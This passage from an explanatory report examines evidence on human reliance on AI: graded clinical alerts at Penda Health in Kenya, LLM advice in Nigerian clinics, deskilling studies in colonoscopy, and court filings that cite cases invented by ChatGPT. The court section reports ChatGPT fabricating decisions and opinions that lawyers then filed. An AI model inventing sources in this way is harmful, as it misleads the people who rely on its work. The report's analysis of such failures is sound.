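Even if the figures were correct, the result would apply only to a brainstorming session with one chatbot. Requiring at least 16 interactions could also have made some people ask questions they didn't need, which is different from choosing to ask more because the work is difficult. A doctor may need one question for a routine case and 20 for a rare disease, and a fixed cap would stop her when she most needs help.

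## Graded alerts and AI advice in working clinics

An employer can let an AI system check every decision but limit how often it interrupts staff, instead of capping how often they use it. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has done this since January 2025 with a tool called AI Consult. Two large studies have measured how the tool affects the care of real patients.

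Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a medical doctor. Clinical officers treat people of all ages for all kinds of illness, often with no senior colleague to ask.

### From a button to a background check

The original AI Consult, launched in February 2024, gave advice only on request. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose a type of feedback, and an OpenAI language model commented on the case. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed usage logs and found lower use, rising from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months.

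Some clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that they clicked the button only for complex or unclear cases. This saves time, but a clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask for help. Clinicians also preferred short answers, choosing a one-paragraph summary in 61% of requests and the comprehensive, multi-paragraph version in 15%.

Clinicians often changed nothing in response to advice, even when they had asked for it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from mid-2024 in which a clinician had requested the comprehensive version of the advice. The clinician made no changes in 62% of these cases, including 362 in which the advice would have helped.

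The current version runs in the background. Whenever a clinician fills in the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines and moves to another field, the software sends the record to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

- Green means no concern, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or ignore it.
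- Red means a serious concern. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to view and acknowledge it before continuing.

In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. A red alert pointed out that the tests showed no infection that the drug would treat, and the clinician removed the prescription. The clinician could also have acknowledged the alert and changed nothing. (In the nudge trial described earlier, a red light cast doubt on the AI's recommendation. At Penda, it casts doubt on the clinician's work.)

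Grading the alerts matters because the software checks so much. In the study by Korom and colleagues, it produced 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, or between seven and eight per visit, and a pop-up for each one would have been too disruptive.

### Setting the threshold for red

AI Consult sets its alert thresholds through written definitions and examples, whereas many alert systems use a number, such as a predicted risk of 10%. Penda defined each colour in the prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every record, and added examples of red, yellow and green responses. To move the threshold, staff reworded the definitions or changed the examples. They included examples in which missing vital signs led to a red alert, because a clinician needs a patient's temperature, pulse and breathing rate to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

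In early tests, the model also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The missing questions were reasonable, but acting on every alert would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians recorded histories, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold.

Testing also exposed a loop in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another. If an alert about an earlier part of the visit appeared while a clinician was still typing her notes, the software treated her acknowledgement as a sign that the notes were finished, so it checked them. Because they were incomplete, she could get another red alert, and acknowledging that one triggered another check. Penda fixed the problem by no longer running a check when a clinician acknowledged an alert. Changing the definition of red would not have removed these alerts, because the model was correctly flagging incomplete notes.

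Timing caused other problems. Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. After the launch, staff observing clinicians found that responses arrived too late to be useful because so many people were using the tool at once, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. The green tick also removed a delay, because clinicians without it had paused to see whether an alert was coming.

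Korom and colleagues checked the colours against the ratings of independent physicians, who reviewed the records without knowing what the AI had advised. The table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error for each final colour the software gave.

| Final colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| **Yellow** | 35.3% | 54.0% |
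| **Green** | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours therefore help to identify errors in diagnosis and treatment, but not in the choice of tests, where about 30% of cases had errors whatever the colour. The physicians also found fault with a third of the treatment plans marked green, so a clinician who takes the green tick as approval could easily make an omission error. Some of these faults are matters of opinion, however, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

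### Alerts "left in red"

Penda gave the background version to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic, and ran it in shadow mode for the rest. This let Penda compare what clinicians did when they saw an alert with what others did when the same kind of alert was hidden.

Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the software checks again and will probably return yellow or green. If a visit is left in red, the clinician may have never seen the alert, closed it unread, or read it and disagreed.

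At first, the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good, and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and training sessions used real cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda also told each clinician their own rate and which tenth of their peers it put them in. Many were surprised by their position.

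The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not. The clinicians with the lowest rates reached zero, while the rates of those with the highest rose again towards the end. The rankings cannot account for all of the fall, because Penda was also making the tool faster and more reliable in the first weeks.

When the hidden alerts are right, shadow mode deprives clinicians of warnings that could help patients. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group, and the software had silently logged several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the AI Consult group, an infant with low oxygen died despite several red alerts. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because pop-ups did not appear reliably in the first weeks.

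### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025 (their totals for the two groups add up to 39,579). A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

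These are relative reductions from high error rates. The study's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, which means clinicians avoided one treatment error for every 14 patients they saw with the tool. In the first month, before the campaign, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance.

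Clinicians with AI Consult also came to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share among other clinicians stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned the narrower skill of writing notes that the software would not flag.

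This ambiguity also affects the error rates, because the physicians rated the records and not the patients. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but had not written down the answer would seem to improve once an alert prompted her to record it. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits, and the models' ratings showed a larger drop in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the physicians' ratings did. The larger drop is consistent with clinicians writing partly for a language model, though the physicians' ratings show that this does not explain the whole gain.

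Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, that would add more than an hour to the day.

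OpenAI funded the study, employed some of its authors, and selected the physicians who rated the records. Most of the other authors worked for Penda, which had built the tool and wanted it to succeed. Blinding the physicians reduces the risk of bias, but results from a team with less at stake would be stronger evidence.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published such results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in *Nature Medicine*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, but two authors held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025.

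The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Six family physicians judged the cases without knowing whether the clinician had used AI. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

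An odds ratio below 1 means that failure was less likely with AI Consult after adjustment, whereas the raw failure rate was higher with it. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the raw totals would make AI Consult look worse than it was.

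An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic with sicker patients** | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| **Clinic with healthier patients** | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| **Both clinics** | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

In each clinic, failure is a quarter less common with AI. It is more common in the combined figures only because most of the AI patients attended the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate of AI Consult's effect. The model also adjusts for differences between individual clinicians, which may have contributed to the reversal.

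The adjusted result corresponds to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial was large enough to detect a fall in the failure rate by half, from 2% to 1%, but not by a quarter. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The comparison may also understate the benefit of AI Consult, because the on-request version had been available at all 16 clinics in 2024 and some clinicians in the control group had probably learned from it.

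As in the earlier study, the records improved more clearly than the patients' health. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But the trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure, among other measures. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may not persist.

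### How clinicians responded to red alerts

Unlike most hospital records on drug alerts, the trial also included expert judgements of both the AI's advice and the clinicians' responses. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, neutral in 4.0%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%.

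The trial's breakdown of the 1,000 cases shows where the unjustified responses came from:

| Clinician's response | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed the advice in full** | 180 | 15 |
| **Followed it in part** | 86 | 487 |
| **Did not follow it** | 18 | 214 |

Of the 716 responses that the panel faulted, 701 came from clinicians who had followed the advice only partly or not at all. The other 15 came from clinicians who had followed it in full, and the panel presumably faulted these because the advice was poor. On this evidence, under-reliance was a much larger problem than over-reliance with red alerts at Penda, and encouraging clinicians to be more sceptical of the AI would have made matters worse.

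In the Boston study described earlier, reviewers judged that 68% of the sampled overrides of ordinary drug alerts were appropriate. At Penda, the panel accepted only 18 of 232 outright rejections of the AI's alerts (8%). The two groups of reviewers used different criteria, but a gap that wide suggests that the AI's alerts deserved more attention than the warnings in older prescribing software.

Clinicians may have done better than the panel's verdict implies. The panel worked from the record, which may omit a good reason for rejecting advice, such as the patient being unable to pay for a test. Advice can also be safe without being necessary. If an alert recommends three things and the clinician does only the two that matter, she has followed it in part. More than half of the cases involved advice that was followed in part, so the total depends heavily on how strictly the panel judged them.

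### Whether to reward cleared alerts

One way to get clinicians to follow good advice is to reward them for it, as Penda did with its rankings. Agweyu and colleagues' trial added no such incentives, so its audit cannot show how clinicians respond to red alerts when they are rewarded for following advice. The left-in-red rate falls whenever a change turns a red alert yellow or green, even if the change is for the worse.

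One clinician in Korom and colleagues' survey reported that the software gave a red alert for injected medicine even after the clinician had recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. If the record was accurate, the injection was probably right, but keeping it would count against the clinician in the rankings, and the easiest way to improve the score would have been to prescribe tablets instead.

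Suppose that pressure from rankings made clinicians 40 percentage points more likely to follow any red alert in full, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. By the audit's figures, they would follow about 367 more safe recommendations and 17 more unsafe ones for every 1,000 alerts. To cancel the gain, an unsafe recommendation would have to do about 22 times as much harm as a safe one does good. That ratio is favourable, but it does not guarantee a net benefit, because much safe advice concerns small improvements and one wrong drug can put a patient in hospital.

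Some evidence suggests that clinicians struggle to pick out harmful advice. In the records from 2024, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of 115 potentially harmful recommendations (58%) but acted on only 22% of the beneficial ones. This looks alarming because it suggests that they were more likely to follow bad advice than good.

However, the comparison is weaker than it looks. When the researchers rechecked the recommendations rated as major safety concerns, they found that many were judgement calls. Most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then kept her own plan could count as having adopted harmful advice, even though the AI hadn't changed that plan. These records also come from the on-request version, which predates the rankings. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was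 harmed as a result.

Korom and colleagues found no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm during the campaign, but they relied on 12 safety reports from staff, and such reports could easily miss an unnecessary prescription. More reassuringly, the blinded physicians found fewer errors in the weeks when the left-in-red rate fell, so clinicians must have cleared many of the alerts by improving the care or at least the record of it. Neither Kenyan study measured how often clinicians accepted unsafe advice with and without the rankings. Until someone does, a clinic that ranks its staff could exclude from the rankings any alert that a clinician rejects with a written reason, and have a senior colleague read a sample of those reasons.

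### Advice without grades in Nigeria

Encouraging people to follow an AI more often helps only if most of its advice is good. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested AI advice more strictly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a community health worker wrote a care plan, received written feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and later rated both versions of the plan. For the 491 patients in the main comparison, the physician saw the two versions in random order and was not told which one had been revised after AI feedback.

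The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient, with no colours to show which mattered most, and the health workers followed 34% of them. Only 53% of the suggestions would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, while 35% would have moved it further away and the rest had no clear effect. The health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away, so they were almost no better than chance at choosing the right advice.

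The physicians found little or no improvement in the revised plans. They found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The effect on laboratory testing was mixed. After the AI's feedback, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, of which one was positive, and dropped 31 malaria tests, of which one would have been positive.

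The health workers were enthusiastic and said the feedback helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. They reported AI errors in only 0.5% of cases, yet more than half said in a final survey that the AI had made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the workers may have under-reported errors because each report required a written explanation. Requiring a reason for every rejected alert could similarly discourage justified rejections, so the explanation should take no more than a few words.

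The two countries' results do not show that graded alerts work better than ungraded advice. The health workers had less medical training than Penda's clinicians and, unlike them, knew that their plans would not affect the patient. The models also had different instructions, and a plan that differs from the physician's is not always worse. No one has yet compared graded alerts with ungraded advice directly in a working clinic.

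The Nigerian study raises a question about the Kenyan results, because its findings depended on who rated the plans. Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, using only the written notes. They found errors in significantly fewer of the AI-assisted plans, a drop of 16 percentage points, while the physicians who had examined the same patients found no clear difference. The academic doctors may have been the better judges, since they had more training and gave more credit for treating high blood pressure. But they could not know what the health worker had failed to notice or write down. The panel that rated 92% of Penda's red-alert advice as safe had the same limitation, and a doctor who had examined those patients might have agreed with the clinicians more often.

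## Whether regular use weakens unaided skill

Clinicians at Penda triggered fewer red alerts over time as they worked with AI Consult, so using AI may teach people something. It may also cause deskilling, a decline in what professionals can do without the AI after they have used it for a while. Deskilling matters for over-reliance because people who can no longer do a task alone are less able to check the AI's work.

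In the checking formula, deskilling lowers d, the chance that a check catches an error. In the loan officer's case, a wrong decision costs 100 and a check costs 2. Suppose the AI errs in 6% of cases. While she can catch half of its errors, a check saves 3 on average, which is more than it costs, so she checks every case and 3% of her decisions are wrong. If a year of reading the AI's assessments reduces that share to a quarter, a check saves only 1.5 on average, which is less than it costs. She then stops checking, and 6% of her decisions are wrong, even though the AI's error rate hasn't changed.

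### A fall in detection in Poland

The main test of deskilling so far comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the live video. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Clinics can switch the AI off for some patients, so researchers can compare the same doctors' detection rates with and without it.

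Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop.

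This study compared detection before and after the centres introduced AI, but other things changed too. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The study cannot test this because, as Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, it did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The researchers did not know why 37% of patients had a colonoscopy, which limited how well they could adjust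 for this.

Another result makes a general change of this kind more likely. With AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, AI typically raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Either deskilling was severe enough to cancel the AI's help, or something else lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards deskilling, and suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the unaided groups had already lost some skill. A change in patients or workload seems a simpler explanation.

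Most of the fall came from doctors who had started with high rates. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, as a possible reason for the large falls at the best centres. But it can't explain a fall in the overall average, because doctors with unusually low rates should have improved at the same time.

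If the doctors did get worse, they may have got used to waiting for the AI's marker rather than lost a skill. Osmani doubted that clinicians with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months. An eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. A habit like that might fade within weeks of removing the AI.

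Not every decline is harmful. In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus on something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning for growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist also quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that cyber-attacks and IT failures would suddenly leave doctors to work without AI.

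### No clear fall in Norway or Japan

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert review of AI risks, relied on the Polish result. Four months later, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reported a prospective trial that found no such decline. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish study and this one. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which does not require a laboratory result.

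The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Their apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, because doctors with lower rates performed a smaller share of them in the last phase.

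The trial does not rule out a modest loss of unaided skill. Based on the raw counts, the experienced doctors' unaided rate could have fallen by as much as 5 percentage points or risen by almost 3. In the Polish study, the fall could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. A true loss of 3 points would therefore fit both studies, and the difference between their results could be due to chance.

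The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, though the plan called for at least 100 each. The seven were also still learning, and might have improved with ordinary practice in the 17 months that, on average, separated the first and last phases. Their rate could therefore have stayed level even if the AI did some harm, and the trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used it.

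*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors switched between working with and without it. The analysis covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 matched patients, half of them examined with AI, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Unaided detection did not decline. It improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed, and did not change significantly among the others.

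An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the study team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced endoscopists, who were not part of the Polish study. A weakness of the Japanese study is that doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could mask a loss of skill.

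Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. High-grade adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, and invasive cancers were more common in the group examined without AI. Henry and East suggested that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This harm would occur while doctors use the AI, so it would not show that their unaided skill had weakened.

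In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group gave the figures for high-grade adenomas as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, and for cancers as 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. The group replied that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 2 cm across, too large for AI to affect their detection much. It therefore thought the two sets of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed.

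The counts in the reply support the group on high-grade adenomas. Doctors found 79 without AI and 72 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each, which is a very small difference. The percentages differ more, probably because they are shares of all the growths found, and the AI added many small ones to the total. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in cancers, 31 versus 16, but a difference between the patients could plausibly explain it.

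### A large American study without a test of unaided skill

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected US veterans' health facilities that received AI devices with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

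*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies but could not measure unaided skill, because the researchers had no record of which ones used the AI. The results are still relevant to the Polish team's idea that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided group have lost skill. The comparison doctors in this study worked at facilities without the devices, and detection still improved by about 5 points more where AI was available, so at least part of the benefit is real.

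Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that deskilling remains an open question. A quarter of the 124 endoscopists surveyed worried about over-reliance. The veterans' health system has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which will make deskilling harder to study there because no doctors without access to AI will remain for comparison.

### Why the colonoscopy studies disagree

| Study | Doctors | Unaided work measured | What counted as a detection | Unaided detection |
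|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Budzyń and colleagues** (Poland) | 19, all very experienced | On days without AI, in the first months of its use | At least one adenoma | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| **Pedersen and colleagues** (Norway) | 13, six of them experienced | After the AI was gone | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | No significant change |
| **Okumura and colleagues** (Japan) | 53, no novices | In rooms without AI, over three years | At least one adenoma | No decline |
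| **Dominitz and colleagues** (US) | 816, of whom 269 had access to AI | None identified | At least one adenoma | Not measured |

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference between Norway and Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any temporary effect on them could have worn off. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline.

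The choice of measure may also matter. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any growths the doctors missed were probably less dangerous ones. Many of those may have been under 5 mm, a size the Norwegian measure excluded. This does not explain the Japanese result either, because Okumura and colleagues counted adenomas of every size.

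Doctors who pay little attention to an AI are unlikely to become dependent on it. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, perhaps because they had largely ignored it. In *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026), 13 Canadian endoscopists described how they used such software. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using the software because false alarms distracted them. Given that pattern, the Polish veterans should have been among the least affected, but they were not, possibly because their AI came on automatically on AI days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had to turn theirs on.

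Changes in patients and workload most likely caused at least part of the Polish decline. They would explain why the detection rate was low with AI as well as without it, and why there was no similar fall elsewhere. Regular AI use could still have lowered unaided detection by a few percentage points. In a reply printed alongside the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish team described its study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. The team's original paper had proposed one suitable design, a randomised crossover trial in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

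### Giving up sooner without the AI

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report randomised evidence of a short-term effect. They ran three experiments with 1,222 online participants, who were not professionals doing their own work. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and a random group could ask GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and all participants were given three more problems to solve alone. People who had lost the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had never had it.

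The exclusions made the comparison not quite fair. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. In total, exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak solvers probably remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI appeared and based the exclusions on that test. The gap shrank, with the AI group at 71% and the other group at 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but that difference could be due to chance.

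How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. But participants chose how to use it. The few who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without access to it. Neither group had help from AI, so motivation or ability probably explains much of that gap, and may also explain part of the low score among people who asked for answers.

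Each session lasted about 15 minutes, payment did not depend on the answers, and participants could skip problems without penalty. A doctor cannot skip a patient's diagnosis so easily. The participants with AI had also practised less before working alone, so they may have missed a chance to learn rather than lost a skill they already had. That could be just as serious for a trainee. A new loan officer who asks an AI for every assessment may never develop the judgement she needs to check one.

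### Managers' practical judgement

Some professional skills have no simple measure like a detection rate. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes a theoretical paper by Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues on the practical wisdom that managers gain from experience, reflection and dealing with people. They argue that managers who hand too much of their thinking to generative AI gradually lose this wisdom, a process they call "epistemic de-skilling". They expect it mostly under intense time pressure, for example when a manager accepts the AI's answer to a staffing dispute instead of talking to the people involved.

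The paper also describes how AI could strengthen judgement. Lindebaum and colleagues expect managers who know they will have to justify their decisions to think harder when the AI cannot properly explain its recommendation, because they must work out the missing reasoning themselves.

This is a theoretical model of how judgement might change, and it includes no measurements of managers. The part about accountability is more doubtful, because the effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. In the laboratory experiment on bonuses described earlier, managers penalised people who overruled an AI, even when they were right to do so. Having to justify decisions to such managers could teach people to defer to the AI.

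## Reported failures in courts, consulting and war

Most people who accept a wrong AI answer at work never find out. Occasionally the consequences are serious or public enough that a judge, journalist or investigator works out what happened. Their reports describe real work with serious stakes, and can show whether anyone carried out a required check. But the cases are not a random sample, and many of the people giving the accounts have careers to protect, so the reports are a different kind of evidence from experiments or trials.

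### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca filed a brief in New York that cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. They had used ChatGPT for research because, they later said, their subscription to a legal research service gave them too little access to federal cases. ChatGPT made up the decisions and the quotations from them, according to the entry on *Mata v. Avianca* in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris.

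The lawyers should have been the first to check the citations, because lawyers are supposed to read the cases they cite. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two (a tiny c in the checking formula) and almost always exposes an invented one (a d close to 1). Skipping the check therefore made sense only if they thought p, the chance of an error, was practically zero. Avianca's lawyers made the second check, could not find the decisions, and told the court. The lawyers who had cited the decisions then stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

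Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He found the lawyers had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after the warning. The firm disagreed and said its lawyers had made an honest mistake in not realising that the technology could invent cases. Such a mistake is over-reliance and may well explain the original brief, but it does not explain why the lawyers defended the cases after the other side had failed to find them.

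Charlotin's database listed 1,455 court decisions on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Most of these people were representing themselves, but more than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In the United States, decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction.

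A firm's AI policy does not guarantee that its lawyers will check AI output. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When someone pointed out the error, he deleted only the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cited decisions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

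People can also rely on AI without deciding to use it. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes a November 2026 Guardian article reporting that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". A rule covering only chatbots would not have applied to that search.

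### A judge's own order

Judges are supposed to catch errors in lawyers' filings, but their own staff use AI too. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricted diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. The state's lawyers noticed the errors and asked him to clarify the order.

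Wingate replaced the order. At first he declined to explain the errors and called them clerical. In October 2025, after questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, he wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. His office normally put drafts through several levels of review, including a citation check, but this one had gone onto the public record before that review.

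On this account, nobody reviewed the draft, so better training in spotting AI mistakes would not have helped. A system that blocked filing until a second person had signed off on the order might have. However, the account is Wingate's own, and outsiders cannot see the drafts or messages that would confirm it.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

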